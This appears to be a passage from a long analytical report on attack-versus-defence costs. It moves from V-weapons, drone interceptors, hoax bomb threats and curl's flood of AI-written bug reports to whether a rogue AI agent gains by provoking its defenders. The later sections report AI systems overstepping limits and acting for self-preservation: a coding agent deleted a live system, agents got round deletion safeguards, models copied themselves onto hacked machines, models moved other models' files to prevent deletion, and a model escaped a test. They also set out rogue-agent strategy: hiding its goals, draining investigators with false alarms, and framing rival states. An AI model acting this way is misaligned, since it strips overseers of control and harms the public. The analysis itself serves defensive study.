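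The bombing is harder to justify. It cost four times as much as the other defences combined, and in July and August it took about a fifth of the Allies' heavy-bomber effort. The Germans were still launching about 100 V-1s a day in mid-August. The Allied army stopped most of the launches by overrunning the sites in northern France.

But the Allies had also bombed V-weapon sites before the first launch. Johnson's *The V-Weapons Offensive* reports that this took more than 6,000 bomber missions, and cites a view that it delayed the weapons by three to six months, long enough for the Normandy landings to go ahead on schedule. If the bombing did cause that delay, which is not clear, it may have been worth far more than it cost, since a failed invasion would have been a disaster.

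Allied leaders also had a political reason to keep bombing. Nearly 1.5 million people had left London by September 1944, and Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, understood that the government could not risk losing public support. Against the wishes of his bomber commanders, he gave the V-weapon sites priority over everything except the urgent needs of the battle in France. Bombing that barely reduced the launches might still have had some value if it persuaded Londoners that someone was fighting back, though nobody put a figure on that benefit.

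Johnson also blames the V-weapons for a bad decision that the £3.80 figure leaves out. Field Marshal Montgomery had been asking Eisenhower to approve Operation Market Garden, an airborne attack through the Netherlands. When the V-2 threat became clearer, Montgomery included the chance to deal with the rockets in his plan, and Eisenhower approved it. The operation failed. Stopping the rockets was never its main purpose, so they can't be blamed for the whole failure, but Johnson thinks the need to do something about them clouded the Allies' military judgment.

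### When the missiles run out before the money

The loss-avoided rule counts only the $4 million price of an interceptor, which is enough only if the defender can buy another one in time. Suppose the power station's defenders have no guns, one interceptor left and no delivery until next week. There is a 30% chance that a ballistic missile will arrive before then, and the interceptor would prevent an expected $100 million of damage from it. If they fire at the drone now, they save $22.5 million but give up 30% of $100 million, or $30 million. They should hold their fire, although the interceptor's price and the power station's value are the same as before.

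Ukraine faced this choice on a huge scale in 2025, when Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range attack drones and decoys at it. Most estimates put the cost of an attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000, while the most advanced interceptor for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million. Firing one of those interceptors at every drone and decoy would have cost $200 billion, about as much as Ukraine's whole economy produces in a year. Supply was an even tighter limit than money. Lockheed Martin, which makes the interceptor, delivered about 620 of them to all its customers in 2025. At that rate, delivering 50,000 would take about 80 years.

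Ukraine therefore kept its Patriots mainly for ballistic missiles, which few other weapons can stop, and used machine guns, electronic jamming and aircraft against the drones. In 2025 it also began mass-producing small interceptor drones, many of which cost between $1,000 and $5,000, and its president set a target of 1,000 a day. If it takes three interceptors at $2,500 each to bring down a $35,000 drone, the defender spends about a fifth of what the attacker did, and the cost-exchange ratio falls from more than 100 to 0.2. Ukraine still has to pay for radars, crews and repairs to whatever is hit by the drones that get through.

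The US Navy had a stronger case for firing expensive missiles in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in late 2023. By January 2025 the Navy had fired about 120 SM-2 missiles, at roughly $2 million each, and 80 SM-6 missiles, at roughly $4 million each, for a total of about $560 million. A modern destroyer costs more than $2 billion and carries about 300 people. If a drone hit would do $200 million of damage, a $2 million missile is worth firing when it lowers the chance of a hit by at least one percentage point.

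Those missiles protected the warships well, but shipping companies still considered the route unsafe. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half in 2024 as companies sent their ships around Africa. The Houthis imposed most of the cost of this disruption without hitting the ships that took the longer route. By 2025, American fighter jets were shooting down drones with cheaper guided rockets, which cost roughly $30,000 each.

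Cheap interceptors don't help against every weapon. In June 2025 Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, and the United States used an estimated 100 to 150 of its THAAD interceptors to help stop them. The interceptors cost about $13 million each, or $2 billion at most in total, which the American defence budget can easily absorb. But they were perhaps a quarter of the American stock, and the United States was buying only about a dozen a year. At that rate, replacing them would take eight to twelve years.

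Iran also fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar that month. Patriot crews intercepted 13. President Trump said the Americans had let the other one go because it was heading somewhere harmless, but the Pentagon later confirmed that one missile had hit the base, and satellite images showed a destroyed communications dome. Letting a missile fall where it will do no harm saves money and an interceptor, but crews have only seconds to judge which missiles they can safely ignore.

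Governments can fix a shortage of interceptors by paying for more production, but this takes years. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin and the US government agreed to raise production of the advanced Patriot interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000 over seven years. Even 2,000 a year is a small fraction of the number of drones Russia launched in 2025. Interceptor factories also cost money in years when nobody attacks, so a country that builds them pays to guard against possible attacks as well as to stop actual ones.

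European countries faced the problem on a smaller scale in September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in one night. NATO fighter jets shot down up to four of them with missiles that cost several hundred thousand dollars or more. Many of the drones were unarmed decoys, made of plywood and foam for perhaps $10,000 each. The pilots could not have known at night which drones carried explosives, so it was reasonable to shoot, though it would be less reasonable to do so every night. Within two months, Poland and Romania were introducing interceptor drones that cost about $15,000.

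These cases show a limit of the loss-avoided rule. Every shot may be worth its cost, but a defender who takes them all can still run out of missiles, or even money if the exhaustion condition holds. A cost-exchange ratio of 100 is a good reason to start building a cheaper interceptor or to attack the place the drones come from, but not to let a drone hit a power station tonight.

### Losses too large to average out

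Gordon and Loeb warn that their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes that a company treats a 1% chance of losing $50 million the same as a certain loss of $500,000. This is reasonable for a company that can survive the larger loss. A company worth $50 million in total might sensibly pay $1 million, twice the expected loss, to remove the risk, because losing $50 million would wipe it out.

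A country should think the same way about an attack from which it might not recover. Heavy spending may be justified even if such an attack is unlikely and would cost the attacker almost nothing. But few threats are that serious. A rich country can survive many $10 million losses, and it gains nothing by paying extra to avoid each one.

The decision is hardest when a weapon might turn out to be far worse than it first appears. British and American leaders feared that the V-weapons would carry poison gas or germs. According to Johnson, they began a massive programme to develop chemical and biological weapons, and Churchill seriously considered using such weapons first. The V-1s and V-2s that landed in England carried only ordinary explosives. Preparing was probably still sensible, since Germany had chemical weapons and British leaders could not rule out that it would use them. Using gas first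 would have been harder to justify, because it would have invited the attack that the Allies feared.

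## Can false alarms and machine-made nuisance drain defenders?

A false alarm is only a message, so its sender needs no weapon and can be anywhere in the world, whereas Germany had to build and launch every V-1. Most of the cost falls on whoever has to check whether the message is true. Software can write convincing messages very cheaply, so false alarms are probably the easiest way for an AI agent, which has no body, to impose costs on people. The false alarms that have caused trouble so far seem to have come from people, some of whom used AI tools.

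### Bomb threats without bombs

In October 2024, anonymous messages, mostly on social media, threatened to blow up Indian airliners. Rediff (2024) counted more than 170 threatened flights in nine days, about 50 of them on one Tuesday. That day six planes declared emergencies within half an hour, according to Michigan Public's *6 Indian airline flights declare emergencies amid spate of fake bomb threats* (2024). All six landed safely. The Secretariat reported after eleven days that every threat had been a hoax.

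Two former airline officials estimated the airlines' losses at 6 billion rupees, or roughly $70 million. Rediff put the average cost of a disruption at about $180,000 for a domestic flight and a little over $600,000 for an international one. The extra fuel for a diverted plane costs about $120,000, according to an estimate cited by Free Press Journal, and the airline also pays for overtime, landing fees and hotels.

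The $70 million figure looks too high. Spread over 170 flights, it comes to about $420,000 each. That average would require more than half of the flights to be international ones that suffered the full disruption, but only some of the international flights had to divert. An airline executive told The Secretariat that an incident could cost anywhere from $30,000 to $480,000. If every threat had cost the lower amount, the total would have been about $5 million. Posting a threat costs almost nothing, so even the lower total is enormous by comparison.

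During the wave, India's aviation security agency revised its guidance for the committees that assess threats. It told them to give more weight to the credibility of the source, including whether the message came from an anonymous account. This let more of the threatened flights carry on as normal.

The run of hoaxes alone could not have justified this change. Suppose a bomb on an airliner would cost $1 billion, counting the lives lost, and diverting the plane costs $400,000. Diverting makes sense if the chance of a bomb is above 1 in 2,500. Even if one threat in 100 were real, 170 threats in a row would all be hoaxes about 18% of the time, so the record can't show that the chance is as low as 1 in 2,500.

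The content of the threats is better evidence. Someone who threatens 50 flights at once would have to get 50 bombs through airport security to be telling the truth, so a large batch of threats is less believable than a single one. He could still have smuggled one bomb aboard and lied about the other 49.

### A picture of a broken bridge

On the night of 3 December 2025, a small earthquake shook north-west England. A picture then spread on social media, appearing to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge, which was undamaged. The stoppage affected 32 services.

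Two weeks later, CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) noted that nobody had verified where the picture came from, although people suspected that AI had generated it. So it may have been a prank or a joke that spread further than intended. Few passengers noticed, because most trains at that hour carried freight or sleeping travellers. The railway expert Tony Miles told the BBC that he thought the bigger problem was sending out an inspection team, which could disrupt the team's other work for days. The user defrost reposted his comments on the forum Hacker News.

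Network Rail was right to stop the trains, as were the police in the earlier example to close the railway line on the first day. Even a small chance that a bridge is broken justifies a 90-minute stoppage. When a photograph of damage appears just after an earthquake, there is at least a small chance that it is real, unless there are strong signs that it is fake.

A quicker check would have reduced the disruption from the hoax. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister, Lord Hendy, said that Network Rail had treated the picture like a phone call from a member of the public. In such cases, it slows or stops trains and sends staff to look while it consults drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure. If a camera had shown an intact bridge within five minutes, the picture would have delayed hardly anyone, however realistic it was.

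### How many alarms are worth checking?

Let c be the cost of checking an alarm, p the chance that it is true, and M the loss from missing a true one. If checking would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when

pM > c.

Suppose a security team gets one true alarm a week. Missing it would cost $100,000, and checking any alarm costs $500. The team should check every alarm as long as at least 1 in 200 is true. At that ratio, it spends $100,000 a week on checking, the same amount it would lose by ignoring every alarm. More false alarms can't increase its losses further, provided that it stops checking once checking would cost more than ignoring the alarms, and that ignoring them doesn't encourage more real attacks.

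Most teams would run out of time long before reaching this limit. Suppose the team can check only 20 alarms a week and cannot tell which are likely to be true.

| False alarms a week | Chance of checking the true one | Spending on checks | Expected loss from missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $500 | $0 |
| 19 | 100% | $10,000 | $0 |
| 99 | 20% | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| 199 | 10% | $10,000 | $90,000 |

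Each false alarm up to the 19th makes the team spend more money. After that, spending stops rising, and further false alarms help the attacker only by making the team more likely to miss the true one. A thief might likewise set off a shop's burglar alarm every night until the shopkeeper switches it off. The table assumes that the team checks its twentieth alarm as carefully as its first. If false alarms make people careless, an effect called alarm fatigue, the team is even more likely to miss the true one.

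The team could hire more people, since checking all 100 alarms in the third row would cost $50,000 and save $100,000. A filter would be cheaper. If one cost $1 per alarm, threw out 90% of the false alarms and wrongly threw out 10% of the true ones, about 11 alarms a week would be left to check. The filter, the checks and the lost true alarms would cost about $15,500 a week on average, compared with $90,000 without the filter. So even a filter that loses a tenth of the true alarms can save a lot of money, but only if it recognises most of the false ones.

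### The curl project and its bug bounty

The volunteers who maintain free software have had to do this kind of triage. curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. A handful of maintainers assess the reports of security flaws. For years the project also paid a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a real flaw.

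Chatbots made it easy to write a security report that looks serious but is wrong. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that about 15% of submissions to curl used to be successful, but only 5% were in 2025, when the number of reports reached a record. The maintainers therefore had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, instead of about seven. Stenberg (2025) described a quiet week at Christmas that year in which nine reports arrived and one was real. Some of the others took a long time to disprove.

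According to LWN, curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

Ending the bounty made sense because many of the senders wanted money. If a reward is $1,000 and a chatbot's guess has a 1% chance of winning it, a sender earns an average of $10 for two minutes of work. But ending the bounty would not deter a sender who wanted to waste the maintainers' time.

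The junk reports did stop. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that from March the share of reports that were confirmed as flaws was back to 15% or 16%. The end of curl's bounty may have helped, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, so better AI models probably helped more.

Yet the maintainers' workload grew. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, wrote that he spent almost all his days on them and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports described an ordinary bug that wasn't a security flaw. Counting the confirmed flaws as well, more than half the reports pointed to something real. In the terms of the formula,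 p had risen, M was usually small, and there were far more alarms. A filter that only catches false reports can do little to reduce this workload.

Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore reports written with AI, because the flaws are real and ignoring them would leave users exposed. Dismissing the minor flaws wouldn't help either, because if curl refuses to list a genuine one in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

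The companies that use curl could easily afford to pay for more maintainers, but the reports go to a small team that can't charge those companies for the work. An attacker could therefore harm a rich economy without exhausting its wealth, by overwhelming the few people who maintain something it depends on.

### A thousandth of the cost

Happe and colleagues write that attacking costs three orders of magnitude less than defending, and that automated defences detect only around 62% of attacks. These figures come from an experiment that did not measure the burden junk reports place on human reviewers, although they can seem to because they appear just after the paper's account of curl.

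In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) studied AI agents that read bug reports and repair the software automatically. They generated 51 hostile reports and gave them to one such agent, which worked on private copies of five well-known projects. Thirty-eight were meant to make the agent introduce a security hole, and 13 were meant only to waste time and computing power. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 46 cases.

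| Step | Average cost per report |
|---|---|
| Writing the hostile report | $0.0003 |
| Screening it with the best single filter | $0.0027 |
| Running the repair agent on it | $0.87 |

Running the agent cost almost 3,000 times as much as writing the report, which accounts for the three orders of magnitude. The experiment's figures exclude the cost of human review. If a maintainer's time is worth $100 an hour and a report takes an hour to review, the ratio is more than 300,000. An attacker could write a million reports for about $300, but the ratio would not hold at that scale, because a maintainer has limited time and would not spend a million hours reading them.

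The 62% is the share of reports that at least one filter caught, 32 out of 51. The best single filter caught 24, or 47%. All the filters together caught only three of the 13 reports meant just to waste time. This isn't surprising, because the filters mostly checked for signs of malice, and a plausible request for pointless work may not contain any. If a filter caught the same share of the 99 false alarms in the earlier example, the security team's chance of checking the true alarm would rise only from 20% to about 26%.

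Combining filters also rejects more genuine reports. Przymus and colleagues tried some of the filters on 100 genuine reports from one project. The best filter wrongly flagged three, but another that contributed to the 62% flagged 34. They warn that tired analysts switch off a filter that raises too many false alarms.

The experiment was small and used models from 2025. Newer filters may do better, though they will also have to screen reports written by newer models.

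### Does the drain last?

The airlines and the railway recovered quickly. Network Rail had trains running again in 90 minutes, and the Indian authorities adjusted within weeks. Someone could check each warning by searching a plane or looking at a bridge, and the defenders didn't have to stop accepting warnings from the public. It takes longer to find out whether a claimed software flaw is real and how much it matters.

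curl eventually closed its reporting channel for a month. Stenberg announced that from 1 July to 3 August 2026 the project would accept no vulnerability reports, except from customers with paid support contracts. Afterwards, Stenberg (2026) called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and worked on things they had neglected. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited but said it would surprise him. No company bought a support contract to keep its access, which he took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried.

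Closing the channel can delay reports of serious flaws. On 15 September, six weeks after the channel reopened, a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new scanner, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. It was the first flaw since 2023 that curl had rated as high severity. Stenberg considered a successful attack unlikely because several conditions had to line up, but the team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought forward its next release to fix it. If the report had arrived on 1 July, nobody would have read it for almost five weeks. A project that refused all reports made with AI would probably have missed the flaw.

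In October, curl changed how it sorts reports. Only flaws that look serious now go through the private channel. Researchers post the rest publicly, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. On a quick look, over 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity, so the change removes most of the private channel's traffic. It doesn't reduce the work each report requires, and Stenberg accepts that it gives attackers a little longer to exploit minor flaws. But serious reports can still get through, unlike in July.

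AI has so far become better at raising alarms than at filtering them. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers assessed all of them and confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. The scanner found real bugs in 41 of the 45 cases, but it was much worse at judging which ones mattered for security. A filter would need to judge that well to save the maintainers much time.

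AI tools have helped in other ways. They now write good reproducers, short programs that trigger the reported flaw, so a maintainer can run one instead of arguing over a long report. It is hard to write a working reproducer for a flaw that doesn't exist. AI reviewers also catch mistakes in new code before curl releases it. The maintainers can also invite AI reports when they have time for them. Stenberg (2025) wrote in October that the team had worked through 809 possible problems found by two AI tools, and that about 15% were real.

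The junk reports that led curl to end its bounty had almost stopped within a few months, but the maintainers were still overloaded. In October 2026 Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt strained and that he expected no relief for several months. The load may eventually ease, because curl contains a limited number of old flaws and he has found that it gets harder to find more with each new scan. The number of false alarms has no such limit, so a sender who didn't care whether its reports were true could keep sending them for as long as the maintainers kept reading.

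## Would a rogue AI agent gain by provoking its defenders?

A rogue agent could flood projects like curl with false reports for almost nothing, but it would not necessarily benefit. There is very little research on this question, so most of the answer has to be inferred from how human groups have fared and what AI agents can do. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) profiled a rogue agent much as security analysts profile hackers. They describe even the research on detecting one as thin, and they knew of no confirmed case as of June 2026. They also warn that words like "goal" may fit a program badly. In strategic terms, an agent gains if it ends up with more computing power, money or freedom to act than it would otherwise have had.

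### Programs that copy themselves

One common picture of a rogue agent comes from a 2024 analysis of rogue replication by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites that analysis to argue that an AI system able to copy itself and spread could operate beyond human control, whereas most other dangerous abilities only make existing threats worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the end result as a population of copies that keeps running without authorisation after its original task ends, pays for its own computing, and can't be completely shut down by any single company or government.

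Bollinger and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which leading models could do many parts of the job but not all of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports an estimate that an agent would need to handle software tasks that take a person weeks. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Estimates of how long that length takes to double range from four to seven months. If "weeks" means 80 hours of work, models would reach that length in about April 2027 at the faster rate and August 2028 at the slower one.

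Copying turned out to need less than that. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* showed publicly available models breaking into other computers and copying themselves onto them without human help. The remaining doubt is whether an agent would do so unprompted and then survive for long. The paper notes that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate, and that an agent acting on its own initiative faces more barriers than one that a person has deliberately released.

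### Terrorist groups and rogue agents compared

Human groups that gained by provoking a stronger enemy usually had several of the advantages in this table. The entries for a rogue agent are mostly guesses.

| Advantage | Human group | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| People to win over | Those whom the government's response harms | No public of its own, though some people or other AI systems might take its side |
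| Surviving the response | Hides among civilians or in remote areas, but loses skilled members | Replaces lost copies quickly, but needs chips and power that others own |
| Patience | Can wait decades for voters to tire | Doesn't age, but newer models overtake it |
| A demand the target could grant | "Leave our country" | Probably "let me keep running" |

The biggest difference between a rogue AI agent and a group like ETA is that the agent has no public to win over. Spanish repression helped ETA by angering Basques who might then support it. A government that shut down half the internet to catch a rogue agent would also anger millions of people, but few of them would respond by helping the agent. They might vote the government out, which would help the agent only if the next government searched less hard.

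A rogue agent might also gain support from other AI systems. Bollinger and colleagues cite 2026 research in which models moved other models' files to different servers to prevent their deletion. If a government responded to one rogue agent by deleting every similar model, it might give other models a reason to act against it, much as collective punishment can turn moderates into recruits. This is speculative, since behavior in an experiment may not amount to anything like loyalty.

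A rogue AI agent would replace its losses more easily than al-Qaeda did. Al-Qaeda needed years to replace a forger or a planner, but a copy of an agent has all the original's skills as soon as it starts running. Each copy still needs a computer to run on, so the agent would be short of computers rather than skilled people.

A rogue AI agent would gain less from patience than the Taliban did. The Taliban waited twenty years for the Americans to leave, and their opponents did not become ten times as capable in that time. If the length of task that AI models can manage keeps doubling every four to seven months, the models available to defenders after two years will handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long. An agent that could not improve itself or switch to a newer model would fall behind its defenders while it waited.

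A rogue AI would also struggle to find a demand that a government would accept. Kydd and Walter's account of attrition suggests that states give way on things they care little about, and few governments would see a rogue AI that way. To accept a deal, a government would also have to believe that the AI would stop growing once left alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that deals between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and that this balance may not exist with a sufficiently capable AI. A government that expected the agent to get stronger would do better to fight it now, even at great expense, so f in the exhaustion condition could be far above 5%.

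A rogue agent with smaller demands might succeed, for example by extorting money from a frightened company. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the company paid them $4.4 million. But the agent would be extorting only one firm, and the Colonial Pipeline attack drew the White House's attention to the criminals.

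### Why provocation might pay

The Colonial Pipeline attack also shows how an attacker could benefit from the defender's dependence on its own networks. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) recounts that the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The company itself stopped the fuel, and panic buying then emptied petrol stations. Defenders often have to switch off part of a network to respond to an attack on it, and a rich country loses more from this than a poor one.

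A rogue agent could exploit this dependence more widely than a criminal gang could. It could run many copies at once, forcing defenders to respond in many places, and each extra copy would cost only the computing it used. It would have no headquarters to bomb or leader to arrest. *What if Agent 4 breaks out* summarises a fictional scenario in which governments try to lock down the internet. The lockdown affects only the companies that obey it, causes an instant global recession and misses most of the rogue AI's machines. A real blunt response could also fall mostly on people who follow the rules, and it could switch off the AI systems that defenders were using to search for the agent.

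In Carter's model, however, a government gains by hitting back only if more than half of the damage falls on the attacker. If an agent is so well hidden that 95% of the damage from a shutdown would fall on the public, a sensible government won't order the shutdown. Such an agent can provoke only a government that overestimates its chance of hitting the agent, or one whose voters insist that it do something. The earlier evidence about frightened voters and nervous officials suggests that such governments exist, but the agent would be relying on the government to make a mistake.

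A rogue AI agent might gain more by getting someone else blamed. Terrorist groups usually claim their attacks because credit brings recruits. An agent with no supporters to recruit has no use for credit and might prefer that people blamed someone else. Suppose an outage does $50 million of damage, and a government wrongly blames a rival state and imposes sanctions that cost the two countries $10 billion. The sanctions would cost 200 times as much as the outage, and both countries would have less reason to share what they know about the real culprit.

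Such mistakes are plausible. Bollinger and colleagues think that investigators could at first trace an agent to the laboratory that built it, but that this would get harder as the agent acquired its own machines. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that after a cyberattack during an international crisis, the public would direct most of its anger at the rival country, whatever part AI had played. But the accused country would know it was innocent and would have a strong interest in finding the culprit. If it did, the agent would have made enemies of two powerful countries, both with the same grievance.

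### Why it would usually do better to stay quiet

A rogue AI agent runs on the same infrastructure that it would be provoking people to shut down. Bollinger and colleagues note that the most capable models run through a small number of cloud providers. Any shutdown would hurt an agent that depended on those providers at least as much as it hurt their paying customers, and stricter customer checks would hurt the agent further. An agent built on a publicly available model could avoid the big providers, but it would still need chips, electricity and a network connection.

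A rogue agent would probably also need income. In the scenario that Bollinger and colleagues imagine, the agent pays for some of its computing by reporting software flaws for bug bounties. If it also sent floods of false reports, more projects might stop paying bounties, as curl did. Unlike al-Qaeda, an agent that earned its money in the American economy could not damage that economy without losing its own source of income.

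Besides losing the agent money, exposure would give competing companies and governments a common enemy, and they would probably share information that they otherwise keep secret. For this reason, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI less powerful than humans would rationally hide its goals. Agents that never reasoned this out might still behave the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that copies which avoid detection and earn money efficiently would replace copies that don't, so after enough copying, most of the survivors would be good at avoiding detection.

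An agent that expects to be caught has more reason to fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or move against it first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Suppose staying quiet is worth 10 to the agent, and fighting gives it a 5% chance of something worth 100 and otherwise nothing. Fighting is then worth 5 on average, so the agent stays quiet. If it is certain that people will delete it tomorrow, staying quiet is worth nothing, so it does better to fight, even though its chance of winning is still only 5%.

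*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the result a security dilemma, in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects to be shut down, and each side's precautions give the other a reason to act first. Threats would then do little to restrain the AI, because an agent that expects to be deleted whatever it does has little to lose. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter. Provocation therefore seems more attractive to an agent that is already cornered than to one that nobody has noticed.

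### Would draining defenders help it grow?

A small agent could gain on its opponents without making them poorer. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a firm that triples its money every year while everyone else doubles theirs. Its share of total wealth grows each year until the firm owns nearly everything.

Suppose an agent has $10 million of money and computing power, which triples each year if nobody interferes. Its defenders have $30 trillion, which grows by 3% a year. If the agent provokes them, their response costs them 5% of what they have each year, but it also finds and removes a share s of the agent's resources. The agent keeps growing only if

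3 × (1 − s) > 1,

which means that the response must remove less than two-thirds of its resources each year.

| What happens | Agent after three years | Defenders after three years |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays hidden | $270 million | $32.8 trillion |
| It provokes a response that removes half its resources each year | $34 million | $28.1 trillion |
| It provokes a response that removes 80% each year | $2 million | $28.1 trillion |

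In the second row, the agent has cost its defenders more than $4 trillion and is still growing. But the ratio of its resources to theirs is about a seventh of what it would have been if the agent had stayed hidden. Provoking the defenders raises that ratio only if their response takes a smaller share of the agent's resources than of their own, which in this example means less than 5% a year.

Even a response that never touched the agent would help it very little. If the agent is tripling in size every year, making the defenders 5% poorer improves its relative position by the same amount as 17 more days of growth. The agent is so much smaller than its defenders that its own growth matters far more than their losses. It would still need about 14 years to catch up, which gives them a long time to find it.

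Draining the defenders' attention could matter much more. Suppose they are already removing 70% of the agent's resources each year, so that it shrinks by 10% a year. If false alarms occupied enough investigators to cut that share to 50%, the agent would grow by 50% a year. The defenders would hardly notice the expense. But the false alarms would have to occupy more investigators than they caused the defenders to add to the search, and a government that realised what was happening would probably hire more.

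### Could defenders copy whatever works?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposed that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. If so, a rich defender would be fairly safe. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates this with an AI that has acquired 10% of the world's power. The rest of humanity could divide into nine groups, each as powerful as the AI, and each could copy what the AI does. No group should then do worse than the AI, so the AI's share should stay at about 10%.

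Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained in the comments that he meant this as something to assume for the sake of an argument, not as an established fact. Several things could make it false:

- **People may not understand the strategy.** Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that people can't copy a plan that is too complex or subtle for them to follow.
- **They may give their resources away.** Christiano himself worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.
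- **They may be unable to coordinate.** Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that exploiting a weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything.
- **They have more to lose.** An agent could break laws that its defenders have to obey, or damage food supplies that it doesn't need and they do.

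Provocation is another exception, because defenders can't easily provoke the agent in return. The agent has no frightened voters or officials worried about their careers. A false alarm might make it abandon some of its machines, but nothing suggests it would start a long war in response.

Defenders can use attrition too, though, and their wealth gives them an enormous advantage at it. In the example, they are three million times as rich as the agent, so they could spend $3 million for every dollar it lost without losing a larger share of their wealth than it did. If they spent only $1 million per dollar, the ratio bin Laden boasted of, they would lose a smaller share than the agent. They have to find the agent first, so their advantage is most useful while the agent still depends on machines that someone else can inspect.

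### Costs that nobody intended

The damage done by AI agents so far seems to come from agents that misbehaved while trying to finish a task, not from agents trying to provoke an expensive human response. In December 2025, a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was fixing a routine bug. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the system customers were using, which took the service down for 13 hours. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones.

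Such behaviour seems to be getting more common. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first, though some of that increase may come from more people using agents and posting about them.

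Bollinger and colleagues treat harm as a side effect of gathering resources, even in their model of a power-seeking agent. Such an agent could still impose huge induced costs. If it took over a hospital's computers for their processing power, the hospital would have to respond as it would to a deliberate attack.

A government that refuses to overreact to a provocation removes the attacker's reason for trying again. But a coding agent that deletes files because that is the quickest way to finish its work will keep deleting them, however calmly everyone responds, until someone fixes it or restricts what it can do. Defenders who treat such an accident as a provocation might therefore ignore a fault they could have repaired.

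### Would small incidents warn the defenders?

Some people in AI safety hope for a "warning shot", an early, unsuccessful attack by a rogue AI that would alert everyone before a more dangerous one. If there are many rogue agents, an early attack is quite likely even if attacking early is a bad idea. Suppose 100 hidden agents would each need ten years to prepare, and their estimates of that time are spread around ten years with a standard deviation of two years. The most overconfident agent would typically attack after about five years. Its failure might expose the other 99, so patient agents have reason to fear that another agent will attack too early.

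Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks it is dangerous to rely on this. Her *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Elmore argues that a disaster works as a warning only if people already understand the danger, so campaigners still have to persuade people of it.

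The essayist Gwern makes the related point that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If an AI tries something alarming and fails, people can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or a minor bug. A warning could also come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that people might unknowingly pass a point after which advanced AI inevitably leads to catastrophe.

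*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions an incident must meet to change policy. The conditions include being sudden and shocking, being blamed on AI, and making people want less AI development. Cyberattacks may not meet the last condition, because companies can argue that the best protection against hostile AI is more AI. That argument is partly right, which makes it harder for the public to treat an attack as a reason to stop developing AI.

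The events of 2026 offer some support to both sides. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several incidents that drew little response, including an attack in which someone used AI tools to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. But when OpenAI disclosed in July that a model had escaped from a test and hacked another company, members of Congress and fifteen state attorneys general were demanding answers within days. The article suggests that this incident drew a response partly because it made a good story and partly because OpenAI said it mattered, and neither reason has much to do with how much damage the model did.

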